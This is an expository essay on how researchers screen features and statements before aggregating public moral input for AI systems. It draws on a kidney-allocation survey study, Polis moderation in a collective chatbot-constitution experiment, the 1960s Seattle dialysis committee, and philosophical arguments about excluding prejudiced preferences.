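# Screening Out Inadmissible Features and Statements Before Public Moral Input Is Aggregated

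## How public moral judgments are collected, and where screening comes in

Some projects build public moral judgments into artificial intelligence systems, such as chatbots or programs that allocate donated kidneys. Researchers survey people or let them vote, then combine the answers into a single set of weights or rules for the system, a step called aggregation. Screening happens before aggregation. Somebody removes certain inputs, which keeps them out of the result however much public support they have.

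In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions gave each patient's age, drinking habits and general health. The researchers left out race because, they report, most of the people they had consulted beforehand did not find it an acceptable ground for ranking patients.

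In the other case, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about a thousand American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The organisers removed one proposal, "The AI should report illegal activity", from the vote. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives the practical reason that the chatbot has no means of reporting anything.

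Race is a feature, an attribute of a person or case that a survey can show to respondents and a model can assign a weight to. The rule about illegal activity is a statement, a short proposal that other participants vote on. Features and statements reach the final result through different processes, and either can be lost at almost every stage, sometimes without anyone deciding to exclude it.

### From a list of features to a set of weights

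*How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, by the philosophers Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, sets out the feature method in stages, using kidney allocation as the test case. Freedman and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, had already run a small version as a proof of concept.

1. List the features. Researchers ask people which features should influence the decision and also which should not. Freedman and colleagues had 100 online workers name four of each in their own words. A feature can go missing at this point by accident, because people write down only what occurs to them in a few minutes.

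2. Edit the list. The answers come in vague and overlapping, so the researchers sort them into categories and merge the duplicates. They may also add features that ethicists have proposed and respondents forgot. An editor can drop a feature outright or dissolve it into a broader category. Freedman and colleagues discarded everything that the existing American allocation algorithm already took into account, such as medical compatibility, which is a removal with no moral objection behind it.

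3. Test the list. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would show the edited features to new respondents, who say whether each one is morally relevant. That yields a list of features people see as relevant, a list they see as irrelevant, and a list they dispute. Moral screening belongs at this stage, and the researchers still have to decide what to do with the disputed features. Freedman and colleagues took a shorter route. They set aside any category that fewer people had named as a proper consideration than as an improper one, and then kept only the three most popular of those that remained.

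4. Build cases in which the features conflict. People are better at picking out relevant features than at reporting how much each should weigh, according to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg. Researchers therefore invent pairs of patients in which one feature favours the first patient and another favours the second. Space is the difficulty. Three features with two values each make eight possible patients and 28 pairs, which one person can get through in a sitting. Ten such features would make 1,024 patients and more than half a million pairs. A perfectly acceptable feature can fall out for lack of room, and the features that stay lose detail: age, in the kidney survey, became either 30 or 70.

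5. Ask for choices. Freedman and colleagues showed all 28 pairs to each of 289 people, who had to pick one patient every time. Someone who thought that neither patient deserved to come first had no way to record that view. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a later survey website with an extra option, to flip a coin.

6. Fit a model and aggregate. A statistical model turns the choices into weights. Whoever specifies the model can still leave a feature out of it, even one that respondents saw. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a separate model of each person's judgments, whereas Freedman and colleagues pooled all 8,092 choices at once, so that fitting the model and aggregating the public's answers were a single operation.

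For that last step Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats every choice as a contest between two players. Each patient *i* has a positive score *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the probability that a respondent picks *i* over *j* is

$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Their illustration has three patients, *a*, *b* and *c*, with 100 people judging each pair. Suppose 63 people pick *a* over *b*, 72 pick *a* over *c*, and 58 pick *b* over *c*. If *a*'s score is set at 1.00, the best-fitting scores for *b* and *c* are 0.57 and 0.40. The model then predicts that *a* beats *b* with probability 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.57), or about 64%, compared with 63% in the survey. A small mismatch is expected because the model has to match three percentages by adjusting only two scores. Only the ratios between the scores matter, so doubling all of them would leave every prediction unchanged.

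When researchers keep a feature out of the descriptions, respondents' choices contain no direct evidence of how much they would have cared about it. Screening out a feature therefore differs from finding that it has a weight of zero, which would mean that respondents saw the feature and ignored it.

### From submitted statements to a list of rules

In the statement method, participants write the options themselves. The chatbot experiment used a modified version of Polis, an open-source web application, for this method. The paper *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail how the application works.

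Organisers first write a question and add seed statements, which give the first participants something to vote on; the chatbot experiment used 21. Huang and colleagues found that people in pilots without seed statements were often confused and proposed things outside the task. The organisers also choose who takes part, which can keep out many statements because people who are excluded can't submit any. The chatbot experiment admitted only people who said they had recently both read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family.

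Participants then vote and, if they think something is missing, submit statements of their own. The chatbot organisers required people to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before submitting one. Huang and colleagues credit this rule with reducing duplicates and nonsense. It must also have kept out some sensible proposals from people who were unwilling to vote that many times first.

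The next step is moderation, in which a moderator screens statements by accepting, rejecting or rewording each one. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation*, a guide from the non-profit behind Polis, describes two settings. Under strict moderation, the default, nobody sees a new statement until a moderator accepts it. Under permissive moderation, everyone can see it at once, and the moderator may take it down later. A statement rejected under strict moderation therefore leaves organisers no votes to examine, whereas one taken down under permissive moderation may already have many. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Anthropic reports which setting the chatbot experiment used, or how many people had voted on the rule about illegal activity before it was removed.

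The person who wrote a rejected statement gets no notice of the rejection. Moderators cannot restore the statement, but they can paste its text back in as a new seed statement. When a submission contains two ideas, the guide recommends rejecting it and entering each idea as a separate seed statement, so that a vote for one does not count as a vote for the other.

Moderation can remove a large share of what people write. Small and colleagues describe a Taiwanese consultation on Uber in which participants submitted nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed those that were unclear or irrelevant, or that repeated others in different words, which left 98 for analysis. Small and colleagues concede that even light moderation can introduce bias, and that Polis for now relies on "benevolent moderators".

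Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They don't have to see every statement. The chatbot participants cast 38,252 votes, fewer than 40 each on average, although 275 statements passed moderation. Software picks the order semi-randomly, favouring statements that are new, that attract agreement, or that help to tell voters apart. An unpopular statement therefore remains available but is shown less and less often.

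Polis next groups voters using only their votes, not their age, party or other traits. It codes agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0, and fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. Principal components analysis then finds the two directions in which voters differ most, which gives each voter a position on a two-dimensional map. A clustering algorithm uses these positions to divide the voters into two to five groups. Before any of this, Polis removes people who voted on fewer than seven statements, along with their votes. Small and colleagues call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

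Groups matter because of how the winning statements emerge. Organisers can rank statements by group-aware consensus, a measure of agreement across all the groups. For each group *g*, let *N<sub>g</sub>* be the number of its members who voted on a statement and *A<sub>g</sub>* the number who agreed. Polis estimates the probability that a member of the group agrees, and multiplies the estimates together:

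$$\text{consensus} = \prod_{g} \frac{1 + A_g}{2 + N_g}$$

The added 1 and 2 start every group's estimate at one half, so the first few votes cannot move it to 0 or 1.

Suppose voters fall into two groups. In the larger one, 98 people vote on a statement and 89 agree, so the estimated agreement is 90/100, or 0.90. In the smaller one, 48 vote and 39 agree, which gives 40/50, or 0.80. The consensus score is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. If 97 of the 98 agree with a second statement but only 14 of the 48 do, about 76% of all voters support it, yet its score is only 0.98 × 0.30, or about 0.29. As Small and colleagues intended, a majority cannot give a statement a high score when a smaller group opposes it. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90% estimated agreement in every group scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five.

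The chatbot experiment kept statements that scored at least 0.723, so the first of these invented statements would have narrowly missed the cutoff. Huang and colleagues set the cutoff by working down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in the list Anthropic had written for itself. They then merged statements with much the same meaning.

The remaining statements were used to train a language model through Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's post on the experiment, describes the central step, in which a grader model decides which of two possible responses to each prompt in a database is more consistent with a principle. Training then steers the language model towards the kind of response the grader chose. The organisers therefore reworded each public statement to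 begin "Choose the response that". A rule about reporting crimes to somebody outside the conversation offers little basis for choosing between two responses.

### Screening before aggregation and a veto after it

Screening removes an input before people vote on it and the aggregation rule counts their votes. A statement that finishes with a consensus score of 0.29 went through both steps and lost, so moderators did not screen it out.

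Screening also differs from a veto, in which somebody limits the finished result or sets it aside. Freedman and colleagues put a firm limit of this kind on the weights they drew from the public's answers. Their program first finds the largest number of transplants that the available donors make possible, and uses the weights only to choose between solutions that reach that number. Respondents chose the 30-year-old who seldom drank and had no other major health problem in 94% of the comparisons in which that patient appeared, but the program will never give up a transplant to favour such a patient. The researchers had asked people to choose between single patients, never between one patient and two, and they thought it inappropriate to apply the answers to that second kind of choice.

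A transplant surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg about being called at 3 a.m. when a kidney became available. He had only a few minutes to choose which of his patients would receive it. They suggest that a surgeon in that position could consult a program trained on his or her own earlier judgments to predict what the surgeon would say with a clear head. If the prediction differs from the surgeon's first thought, that is a reason to reconsider, but "The doctor still has to decide."

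Both powers can keep a public preference from having any effect, and someone who wanted a particular outcome could use either. A veto is easier to check, because anyone with access to the public's weights and the surgeon's decision can see where they differ. Screening leaves less evidence for that comparison, because the public's judgments or votes on the screened-out input are incomplete or were never collected. The Computational Democracy Project recommends publishing the full data at the end of a Polis conversation, with the rejected statements marked. This is a partial remedy, because readers can see what the moderators removed but not how people would have voted on a statement rejected under strict moderation.

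## What makes a feature or a statement inadmissible

People screen out features and statements for four reasons. The simplest way to tell the reasons apart is to ask what would justify putting an item back.

| Ground | Why somebody leaves the item out | What would justify putting it back |
|---|---|---|
| Morally inadmissible | Letting it count would wrong somebody, however many people want it to count | A better moral argument; public support alone would not be enough |
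| Morally irrelevant | It gives no reason to decide either way | Evidence that it matters after all, or stands for something that matters |
| Out of scope or infeasible | It does not fit the task, or the system cannot act on it | A different task, or a system that can do more |
| Redundant or unclear | Another item already covers it, or readers would take it in different ways | A difference in meaning that the editor missed, or clearer wording |

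The colour of a patient's shirt is morally irrelevant. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make the same point about baldness when they say it would be arbitrary to condemn killing a bald person but approve of killing an otherwise similar person with hair. Race is also no reason to prefer one patient to another, but its irrelevance is not the main reason to exclude it. Suppose most respondents to a survey chose the patient in a blue shirt. The researchers would check whether the colour had a meaning they had overlooked, such as being part of a uniform, and if it had none, they could ignore the result as noise. If most respondents chose the white patient, the researchers would not need to look for a hidden meaning, and a larger majority would make it more urgent to keep race out of the weights.

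The rule about reporting illegal activity was out of scope. It would be in scope if Anthropic connected the chatbot to a police hotline, even if people's moral views stayed the same. Medical compatibility was redundant in the kidney survey because the existing algorithm covered it.

A feature or statement can be inadmissible on more than one ground. In *Should Adherence to Medical Recommendations Be a Requirement for Kidney Transplant Candidacy?*, Butler and Wightman (2026) examine the requirement that patients show they can follow medical advice before doctors will consider them for a transplant. The requirement is meant to direct scarce kidneys to people who can manage the complicated care after surgery. Butler and Wightman call the evidence that it predicts meaningful outcomes equivocal, and if it doesn't predict them, it is irrelevant to its purpose. They also warn that it may worsen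 existing inequities in access to transplants, a moral objection that would remain even if the assessment were perfectly accurate.

### Hard cases among patient features

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in The New York Review of Books in 1976 that even race, which looks like the clearest case for exclusion, is admissible in some settings. He compared two law school applicants. The University of Texas refused Sweatt, who was Black, because state law admitted only white students. The University of Washington rejected DeFunis, who was Jewish, under a policy that set less demanding standards for certain minority groups. Dworkin thought only the Texas policy was unjust, because any case for it had to rely, directly or indirectly, on white people's preference for keeping Black people out. Washington could argue that more Black lawyers would make society more equal, which is a claim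 about justice that does not depend on anyone's preferences. A kidney survey collects only respondents' choices, so a weight for race would rest on preferences, as the Texas policy did.

Age is harder, because respondents can favour a younger patient for different reasons. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg ask whether age is only a stand-in for life expectancy. If it is, age becomes redundant once the survey gives each patient's life expectancy. Some respondents might still choose the younger of two patients with the same life expectancy, perhaps because the older one has already lived longer. Others might think that old people are worth less. If a survey records only choices, researchers cannot tell these respondents apart, and their answers affect the weights in the same way.

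Respondents may treat a patient's drinking before diagnosis as medical evidence or as a reason for blame. A history of heavy drinking is medically relevant if it makes a transplant more likely to fail. Respondents who think that drinkers brought the disease on themselves are assigning blame, which others regard as an unfair basis for the decision. Blame is also hard to establish because, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out, nobody can be certain that drinking caused a particular patient's kidney disease. If a description mentions only the drinking, respondents have to guess at the cause of the disease, and the weight they give to drinking reflects both prognosis and blame.

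People also disagree about whether a criminal record should count. Those who would exclude it can argue that a court has already set the punishment and that denying the person a kidney would add to it. Others can argue that a violent offender has a weaker claim on a donated organ. The feature is also unclear until somebody specifies which crimes count, though specifying them would not settle the moral dispute.

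A patient's dependants have a direct stake in the outcome. A respondent who favours a mother of two may be thinking of the harm to her children if she dies, without ranking her life above a childless patient's, though the childless patient still loses out. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that having five children may strike many people as a reason to favour a parent, but perhaps not a parent convicted of child abuse. People disagree about whether dependants and criminal records should count, which is a reason to ask the public. Neither feature is so plainly wrong to count that researchers should remove it beforehand.

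### Social worth and the Seattle committee

Contribution to society is the remaining hard case, and in the early 1960s a committee in Seattle used it to choose among real patients. Dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood of someone whose kidneys have failed, became a long-term treatment in 1960, when there were far too few machines. Scribner (2002), a physician who helped develop the treatment, describes how a committee of physicians decided who was suitable on medical and psychiatric grounds, and a second committee of seven anonymous people then chose among the patients who remained. Alexander (1962), a journalist for *Life*, identified the seven by occupation: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. Treatment cost $15,000 a year per patient, and a two-year trial had room for ten.

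The doctors told the seven there were no guidelines, but recommended rejecting everyone over 45 and all children. Older patients were more likely to develop other serious complications. The treatment might terrify a child, and nobody knew whether a child could grow on the restricted diet. The doctors also thought it a mistake to accept children if that meant turning away adults who had children. Their advice on age therefore combined medical reasons with a judgment about whose survival mattered more to other people.

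For everyone else, the committee drew up its own list of factors, which included sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance and future potential. Emotional stability had some medical relevance because the treatment was demanding on patients. The committee used much of the rest to judge social worth, meaning the value of a person's life to others, and ranked claims to treatment by it.

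Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. Five patients were competing for two places. The housewife on the committee said that if they wanted the men with the most to offer society, a chemist and an accountant had the best education. The surgeon was impressed that a small businessman was active in his church, which he took as a sign of moral strength. The labour leader thought that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six. The committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker who had six children.

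Another candidate was a housewife from Walla Walla who lived too far away to commute and whose husband could not afford to move the family. The lawyer asked whether the banker was proposing to eliminate her because she could not accept treatment even if the committee offered it. The lawyer framed the reason as feasibility, although the obstacle was her family's lack of money.

Alexander's report appalled many readers. According to the medical magazine Proto (2020), one complaint was that the committee favoured married white people with children and steady jobs. The UCLA Law Review remarked in 1968 that "the Pacific Northwest is no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys", a reference to the American writer who never married and spent two years in a cabin by a pond. The Los Angeles Times (1991) wrote that wives, people of colour and artists also stood a poor chance. In 1972 Congress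 extended Medicare, the public insurance programme, to patients with kidney failure, which removed the need for the committee.

Contribution to society is inadmissible for three reasons. The idea is unclear, as the lawyer on the committee found. He thought that in theory it should decide the matter, but he doubted that he would give a great painting or symphony more weight than the needs of a woman with six children. Contribution is also hard to predict from a sheet of paper about a stranger. A perfect measure would remove both difficulties, but not the moral objection that a patient's claim to stay alive would depend on his or her usefulness to others.

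Medical ethicists have largely accepted that objection. *One and done?*, a 2012 article on repeated access to scarce treatments, lists the criteria that the Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs finds acceptable. These are the likelihood, size and duration of the benefit, the urgency of the case, and the resources that treatment requires. They do not include contribution to society. *What if some patients are more “important” than others?* (2022) raises the question again for emergencies such as Covid-19. A narrower argument for treating a nurse first in an epidemic is that she will then save other patients. This argument is based on the number of lives saved, so it does not require ranking her life above theirs.

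### Hard cases among statements

Suppose a participant in a consultation on chatbot rules writes that the chatbot should refuse to help members of a particular religion. The instruction is clear, and a developer could train a model to follow it whenever users mention their faith, so the only reason to reject it is moral. An insult aimed at the same religion, with no instruction attached, could be rejected on moral grounds and also as out of scope, because it isn't a rule. A moderator who records only that the insult was out of scope hides the moral judgment.

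A statement against diversity training for AI is unclear. Its author may want the developer to stop teaching the model to treat groups differently, to stop it from lecturing users, or to stop it from helping companies write diversity courses. Some supporters may despise the groups that such training is meant to help, and others may object to treating anyone as a member of a group, but the statement itself contains no demand to treat anybody worse. Moderators should ask for clearer wording, or enter the different readings as separate statements, and let people vote. If they reject the statement because they dislike its politics, they are deciding a question they invited the public to answer.

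A rule barring people with criminal records from using AI can be rejected on three grounds. It is out of scope for training a chatbot, because it concerns who may open an account, not how the chatbot should respond. It is unclear, since a criminal record might mean fraud or a minor offence from decades ago. It also has a serious moral problem, because it would cut people off from a general-purpose tool whatever they meant to do with it. The same rule can return when the company consults the public on access if the moderator rejected it as "out of scope", but not if the moderator rejected it as "inadmissible".

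### The argument for screening and the objections to it

The case for moral screening has three premises:

1. Some inputs deny other people equal standing, by treating their interests as less important because of who they are.
2. A method of aggregation passes on whatever goes into it, including inputs of that kind.
3. The people who run the aggregation share responsibility for what they admit.

If all three are true, the people who run the aggregation ought to screen such inputs out.

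The economist John Harsanyi defended a version of the first premise from within utilitarianism. He thought society should try to satisfy people's preferences, but he refused to count those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. In his view, our duties to others rest on goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help that person hurt somebody else out of spite. Malicious people remain members of the moral community, and their other preferences still count.

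Dworkin drew the line between personal preferences, about what people want to enjoy themselves, and external preferences, about what other people should get. He would leave out the external ones. Suppose many healthy citizens want scarce medicine to go to a white patient when a Black patient needs it more. If officials count that wish, the Black patient loses because of what others think of him. Dworkin would leave out kindly external preferences too, because he thought counting them amounted to double counting. If people who never swim support a new pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer benefits from somebody else's preference as well as their own.

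Harsanyi's and Dworkin's tests give different results for the Seattle meeting. Harsanyi's would have admitted the members' reasoning, because none of them expressed malice towards the patients they turned down. Dworkin's would have excluded it, because they were all deciding what somebody else should get. Unfortunately, Dworkin's test would also exclude nearly all of a kidney survey. The respondents are not waiting for the kidney themselves, so their preference for the healthier patient is as external as a preference for the white one.

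In a reply to readers in The New York Review of Books, Dworkin denied that external preferences are bad in themselves. He wrote that a welfare programme may be just, but its popularity cannot make it more just. On that view, researchers can't justify an allocation rule by showing in a survey that most people like it. They can avoid this problem by treating people's answers as evidence about what is right, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do with their model's predictions of what people would say without ignorance, confusion or bias. Researchers who do this have a slightly different reason to exclude judgments that come from prejudice, which is that such judgments are poor evidence.

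Critics can object that screening assumes the moral answer that the survey was supposed to find. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2010) gives grounds for a reply in *Laundering preferences*. He argues that the decision to aggregate people's preferences already limits which preferences can count, because the reason for respecting people's choices is respect for the people themselves. A survey that asks everyone and weights each answer equally assumes that people have equal standing, so it would undermine itself by letting a vote take that standing away. This reply works for race and for the rule against a religion, but the objection still succeeds for drinking, dependants and criminal records, because people who fully accept one another's equal standing still disagree about them.

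The second premise is, if anything, too weak, because aggregation can magnify a prejudice. Suppose 100 people must choose which of two patients gets a kidney, and the patients differ only in race. Ninety people have no preference and split evenly, 45 each way, while the other ten always pick the white patient, who therefore wins by 55 to 45. If the white patient's Bradley-Terry score is 1.00, the Black patient's is 0.82. A program that always picks the higher score will give the kidney to the white patient every time, so the votes of ten people decide every such case.

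Screening can still be needed with a better voting rule. Group-aware consensus, for instance, protects smaller opinion groups, but a small minority may not form a group of its own. Suppose a statement demeans a religious minority with three members in each of two opinion groups. In each group, 98 people vote and 89 agree. The consensus score is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, which is above the chatbot experiment's cutoff of 0.723, so the statement would have passed even if all six members of the minority voted against it. How often this would happen in practice is an empirical question.

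Goodin's further answer is that counting a degrading preference shows disrespect to the people it degrades, even when the prejudice loses. He contrasts output filters, such as legal rights, which block certain decisions, with input filters, which exclude certain preferences from being counted at all. He concedes that a ban on racist talk in a legislature would not stop legislators from passing racist measures and would be little more than a polite fiction, but he thinks it would be worth having for the sake of people's self-respect.

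He also notes that removing an option in advance is not the same as an input filter, because people's prejudices can still shape how they respond to the remaining options. For example, hiding race from a kidney survey prevents respondents from choosing by race, but a prejudiced respondent brings the same prejudice to the other features.

Dworkin illustrates the third premise with a hypothetical Texas admissions committee that has no prejudice of its own and keeps Black applicants out only because law firms would not hire them, or because former students would stop donating. He still thinks the policy unfair, since its promised benefits depend on other people's prejudice. Researchers who aggregate survey answers are in a similar position. They wrote the question, chose the method and meant someone to use the result, so they can't avoid responsibility for it by attributing it to the public.

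Researchers and organisers are also responsible for what they leave out. When researchers exclude a view, they may leave no record of how many people held it, and a society that never measures a prejudice cannot tell whether it is growing. Goodin wants official decisions to ignore certain preferences but does not need people to stop voicing them. So organisers can publish a rejected statement, with the reason, and still keep it out of the count. Researchers can ask people directly whether race should matter without letting the answers affect the weights. This still loses some information, because people's views about a feature do not show how they would have chosen in particular cases. The loss matters little for race, but researchers may need those choices when a feature is disputed, as with dependants.

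### Biases that people disown and exclusions that others impose

Researchers can avoid part of this dispute by asking respondents which features should not count. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do so to find "biases that people themselves recognize as biases". Someone may sincerely believe that race should never decide who gets a kidney and still favour white patients when choosing. Researchers who remove race are applying that person's own standard.

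Harsanyi's theory contains both kinds of exclusion. He first replaced people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind to choose. People can accept that correction as a better account of what they want. He then excluded malicious preferences, even those that would survive the correction. Malicious people who have thought the matter through have no reason of their own to accept this second exclusion, so others have to impose it.

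Surveys blur the difference between excluding a feature by respondents' own standards and excluding it on grounds of equal standing. If 95 out of 100 respondents say that race should not count, excluding it applies the standards of those 95 but imposes them on the other five. Most people surveyed by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's team rejected race, but the team acknowledges that another sample might answer differently. If 60 out of 100 said that race should count, researchers who relied only on respondents' own standards would have to allow it. To exclude it, they would need the argument from equal standing, which does not depend on the percentage. They would do better to state that argument from the beginning, even when nearly everyone agrees with them.

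It can also be hard to say what a person's own standard is. The Seattle lawyer believed in principle that contribution to society should decide, yet expected to be moved by a mother of six. A researcher could treat his sympathy as a bias or as evidence that his principle is mistaken. Goodin faces the same problem when he proposes to count only the preferences that people wish they had. A weak wish to be different does not automatically outrank a strong desire, so he has to appeal to something else, such as people's self-respect, to explain why it should.

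Polis has no stage at which participants say what kinds of statement should not count. A moderator who rejects a statement as hateful therefore imposes that decision on its author, even if almost every other participant would have approved. Organisers could ask participants to vote on moderation criteria before anyone submits a statement. People who voted for the criteria would then have little reason to complain when a moderator applied them, but the decision would still be imposed on those who voted against.

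## Leaving out race and social worth in kidney allocation studies

Unlike a Polis moderator, the kidney researchers, a group centred on Duke University, asked the public what to exclude. The survey that Freedman and colleagues then ran left out race because, according to the researchers, most respondents had objected to using it. It also left out contribution to society, which had more supporters than opponents, because few people had mentioned it.

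### What 100 people named

The experiments took place between autumn 2016 and summer 2017. In the first, 100 online workers imagined a country writing a new policy for its kidney waiting list. They named four attributes that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. They took nine minutes on average and earned 85 cents each.

Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. Freedman and colleagues then removed the categories that overlapped with the existing algorithm and published counts for eight of the rest. The percentages below are based on those counts.

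| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count | Share in favour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 | 89% | Kept |
| Health, behavioural (such as diet and drug use) | 53 | 5 | 91% | Kept |
| Health, general (such as cancer prognosis) | 44 | 9 | 83% | Kept |
| Dependants | 18 | 5 | 78% | Dropped |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 | 69% | Dropped |
| Expected future (life expectancy, quality of life after surgery) | 8 | 1 | 89% | Dropped |
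| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 | 70% | Dropped |
| Attitude (psychological state, readiness for surgery) | 6 | 0 | 100% | Dropped |

The majority test required more people to be for a category than against it, and the popularity cut then kept only the top three. The researchers stopped at three because support fell from 44 mentions for the third category to 18 for the fourth.

All eight categories passed the majority test. Contribution to society passed by 7 to 3, criminal record by 9 to 4 and dependants by 18 to 5. The popularity cut then removed all three, based on how many people had thought of each feature, not how many found it acceptable. So the researchers did not remove social worth on moral grounds. Feasibility is the closest of the usual grounds for screening, since a short survey has room for only a few features.

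Ranking the categories by share in favour would have produced a different survey. Attitude would come first, behavioural health second, and age and expected future would tie for third. General health would drop out. This would also be a poor rule, because six mentions are too few to rely on, even if unanimous.

Freedman and colleagues recognise that their counts reflect what occurred to people. They suggest that only nine of the 100 people thought of criminal records because crime has no obvious link to health, and that 30 might have said yes if asked directly whether a record should count. The five recorded objections to counting dependants are probably also an undercount, because people could list only four attributes that the policy should ignore, and somebody who listed race, sex, religion and wealth had no room left for dependants.

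### The missing count for race

Race does not appear among the eight categories, and Freedman and colleagues give no number to support their statement that most people rejected it.

The researchers also left out most of the answers about what ought not to count. A hundred people could each name four attributes per question, for up to 400 answers to each. The published counts total 225 for "ought" and 37 for "ought not". Some people may have left spaces blank, and some answers must have concerned medical attributes that the researchers discarded. Even so, as many as 363 objections are missing, presumably including those to race. Readers can therefore check the researchers' choices about what to include much better than their choices about what to exclude.

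The popularity cut alone would probably have excluded race. Freedman and colleagues had published two versions of the study in 2018, at the AAAI and AIES conferences. Both describe the selection without the majority test or the table of counts. They report only that age and the two kinds of health were the categories most people thought should be used, and that dependants came fourth with 18 mentions. If that ranking covered every category, at most 18 people proposed race as a proper consideration, too few for it to pass the popularity cut. The majority test would have mattered in a longer survey. With room for a dozen features, the popularity cut might have let in one that a handful of people wanted and dozens opposed.

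The researchers excluded race for moral reasons, to keep the algorithm from learning a bias that people disown. They add that subtler bias could remain, since other features can carry some of race's influence.

### Two explanations for leaving out dependants

*Should AI decide who gets a kidney?*, The Outline's article on the study, gives a different reason for leaving out dependants. It reports that there was "enough dissent" among respondents about dependants that the researchers decided to ignore the feature for now.

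The published counts do not support this explanation very well. Five people objected to dependants, while nine objected to general health and ten to age, both of which the researchers kept. Objections did make up a larger share of the mentions of dependants (22%) than of general health (17%) or age (11%). But the 2018 versions give the fall in popularity as the only reason for stopping at three features, and the 2020 version gives the same reason for the final cut. The Outline quotes three of the researchers but does not attribute the point about dissent to any of them. The reporter may have misunderstood, or one of the researchers may have been describing a discussion that was left out of the papers.

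The two explanations call for different remedies. If the researchers dropped dependants because people disagreed about them, they treated disagreement as a reason to keep a question from the public, and they would need a better way of handling disputed features. If they dropped dependants because few people had mentioned them, asking about them directly would show whether the feature should be included.

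A fourth feature with two values would also have lengthened the survey from 28 pairs to 120. Respondents took about seven minutes for 28 pairs, so 120 would have taken roughly half an hour at the same pace. Freedman and colleagues don't mention length as a reason, though it would have been a sensible one.

### How the researchers shaped the features they kept

The survey question gave age as an example of an attribute that a policy might consider. Freedman and colleagues included an example to steer people towards specific facts about individual patients. They chose age because it had been a common answer in informal trials and allocation policy already used it to some extent, so they hoped it would do little to skew the answers. They concede that it probably made people more likely to name age, and nobody can tell how many of the 80 people who did so were repeating the example. Age might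 well have reached the top three without the example, but its lead is not good evidence of what people care about most. The researchers also don't explain why they kept age despite their rule of discarding attributes already in the existing algorithm. The 2018 versions do not mention the example.

The way the researchers sorted answers into categories also affected the ranking. Behavioural health covered everything that people are generally thought to control. If its 53 supporters had each named one of four habits, in equal numbers, and the researchers had counted each habit separately, every habit would have had about 13 mentions, and dependants, with 18, would have taken third place. If the researchers had instead merged dependants, criminal record and contribution into a single category for a patient's place in society, it would have had up to 34 mentions. That is still fewer than the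 44 for general health, but the gap would no longer have looked like an obvious cutoff. The papers give no sign that the researchers chose their categories to produce a particular ranking, and any set of categories would have favoured some features over others.

For the second survey, the researchers reduced each category to one feature with two values:

- Age was 30 or 70. The younger patient had to be old enough to drink legally.
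- Behavioural health became one alcoholic drink a month or five a day. The descriptions specified that this was before diagnosis, because drinking afterwards disqualifies a patient from the waiting list.
- General health became skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. The researchers chose skin cancer because it is well known, may or may not be fatal, and has nothing to do with kidney disease.

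The 289 respondents, a new group, saw the pairs in random order. Half saw each pair with the patients' positions reversed, in case people tended to favour whoever appeared at the top of the screen.

The study used one example to represent a whole category. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of comparisons, while a patient who differed only in having skin cancer in remission won 76.8%, and one who differed only in drinking heavily won 63.2%. Heavy drinking therefore counted against a patient more than a past cancer did. Freedman and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other examples, such as drinking soda or having skin cancer that is not in remission. They measured a weight for five drinks a day, and it would be a mistake to apply it to diet or drug use just because all three began in the same category.

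The two ages raise a similar problem, because a gap of 40 years makes age unusually likely to decide the case and reveals little about how people would choose between patients aged 50 and 55. The researchers say that a real kidney exchange would need more than two values for age, and they do not recommend using their weights on real patients.

### Asking about each feature directly

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose gathering features, editing them and testing them on new respondents. This would correct the main fault in the first survey, which was that people had to think of a feature before they could give an opinion on it. They plan to gather features from doctors and hospital administrators as well as the public. They admit that editing requires assumptions and can introduce bias, which is one reason for the test. The new respondents may also suggest adding or removing features,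 and the researchers can repeat the process if necessary.

In 2021 the two philosophers reported preliminary versions of the three lists that the test produces:

| List | Features |
|---|---|
| Seen as relevant | Urgency of need, time on the waiting list, likelihood of success, age, current health, life expectancy, quality of life after the transplant; also smoking, drug abuse and alcohol abuse, before or after diagnosis |
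| Seen as irrelevant | Race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth, reliance on government assistance |
| Controversial | Mental health, record of violent or non-violent crime, number of children or elderly dependants |

The paper describes the levels of agreement in words, without percentages. The "vast majority" agreed on the irrelevant features, almost all agreed on most of the relevant ones, and "most" thought that smoking, drugs and alcohol should matter. The paper does not specify how evenly people had to divide before a feature counted as controversial. It cites the survey behind these results as work in progress by Doyle and colleagues.

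In the earlier survey, clear majorities of the people who mentioned dependants or criminal record thought they should count, yet both features are controversial here. The samples and wording differed, so the two surveys don't strictly contradict each other. But we would expect this pattern if the open question missed many objections. Someone who thinks dependants should not matter may never bring them up, but will still say no when asked if they should.

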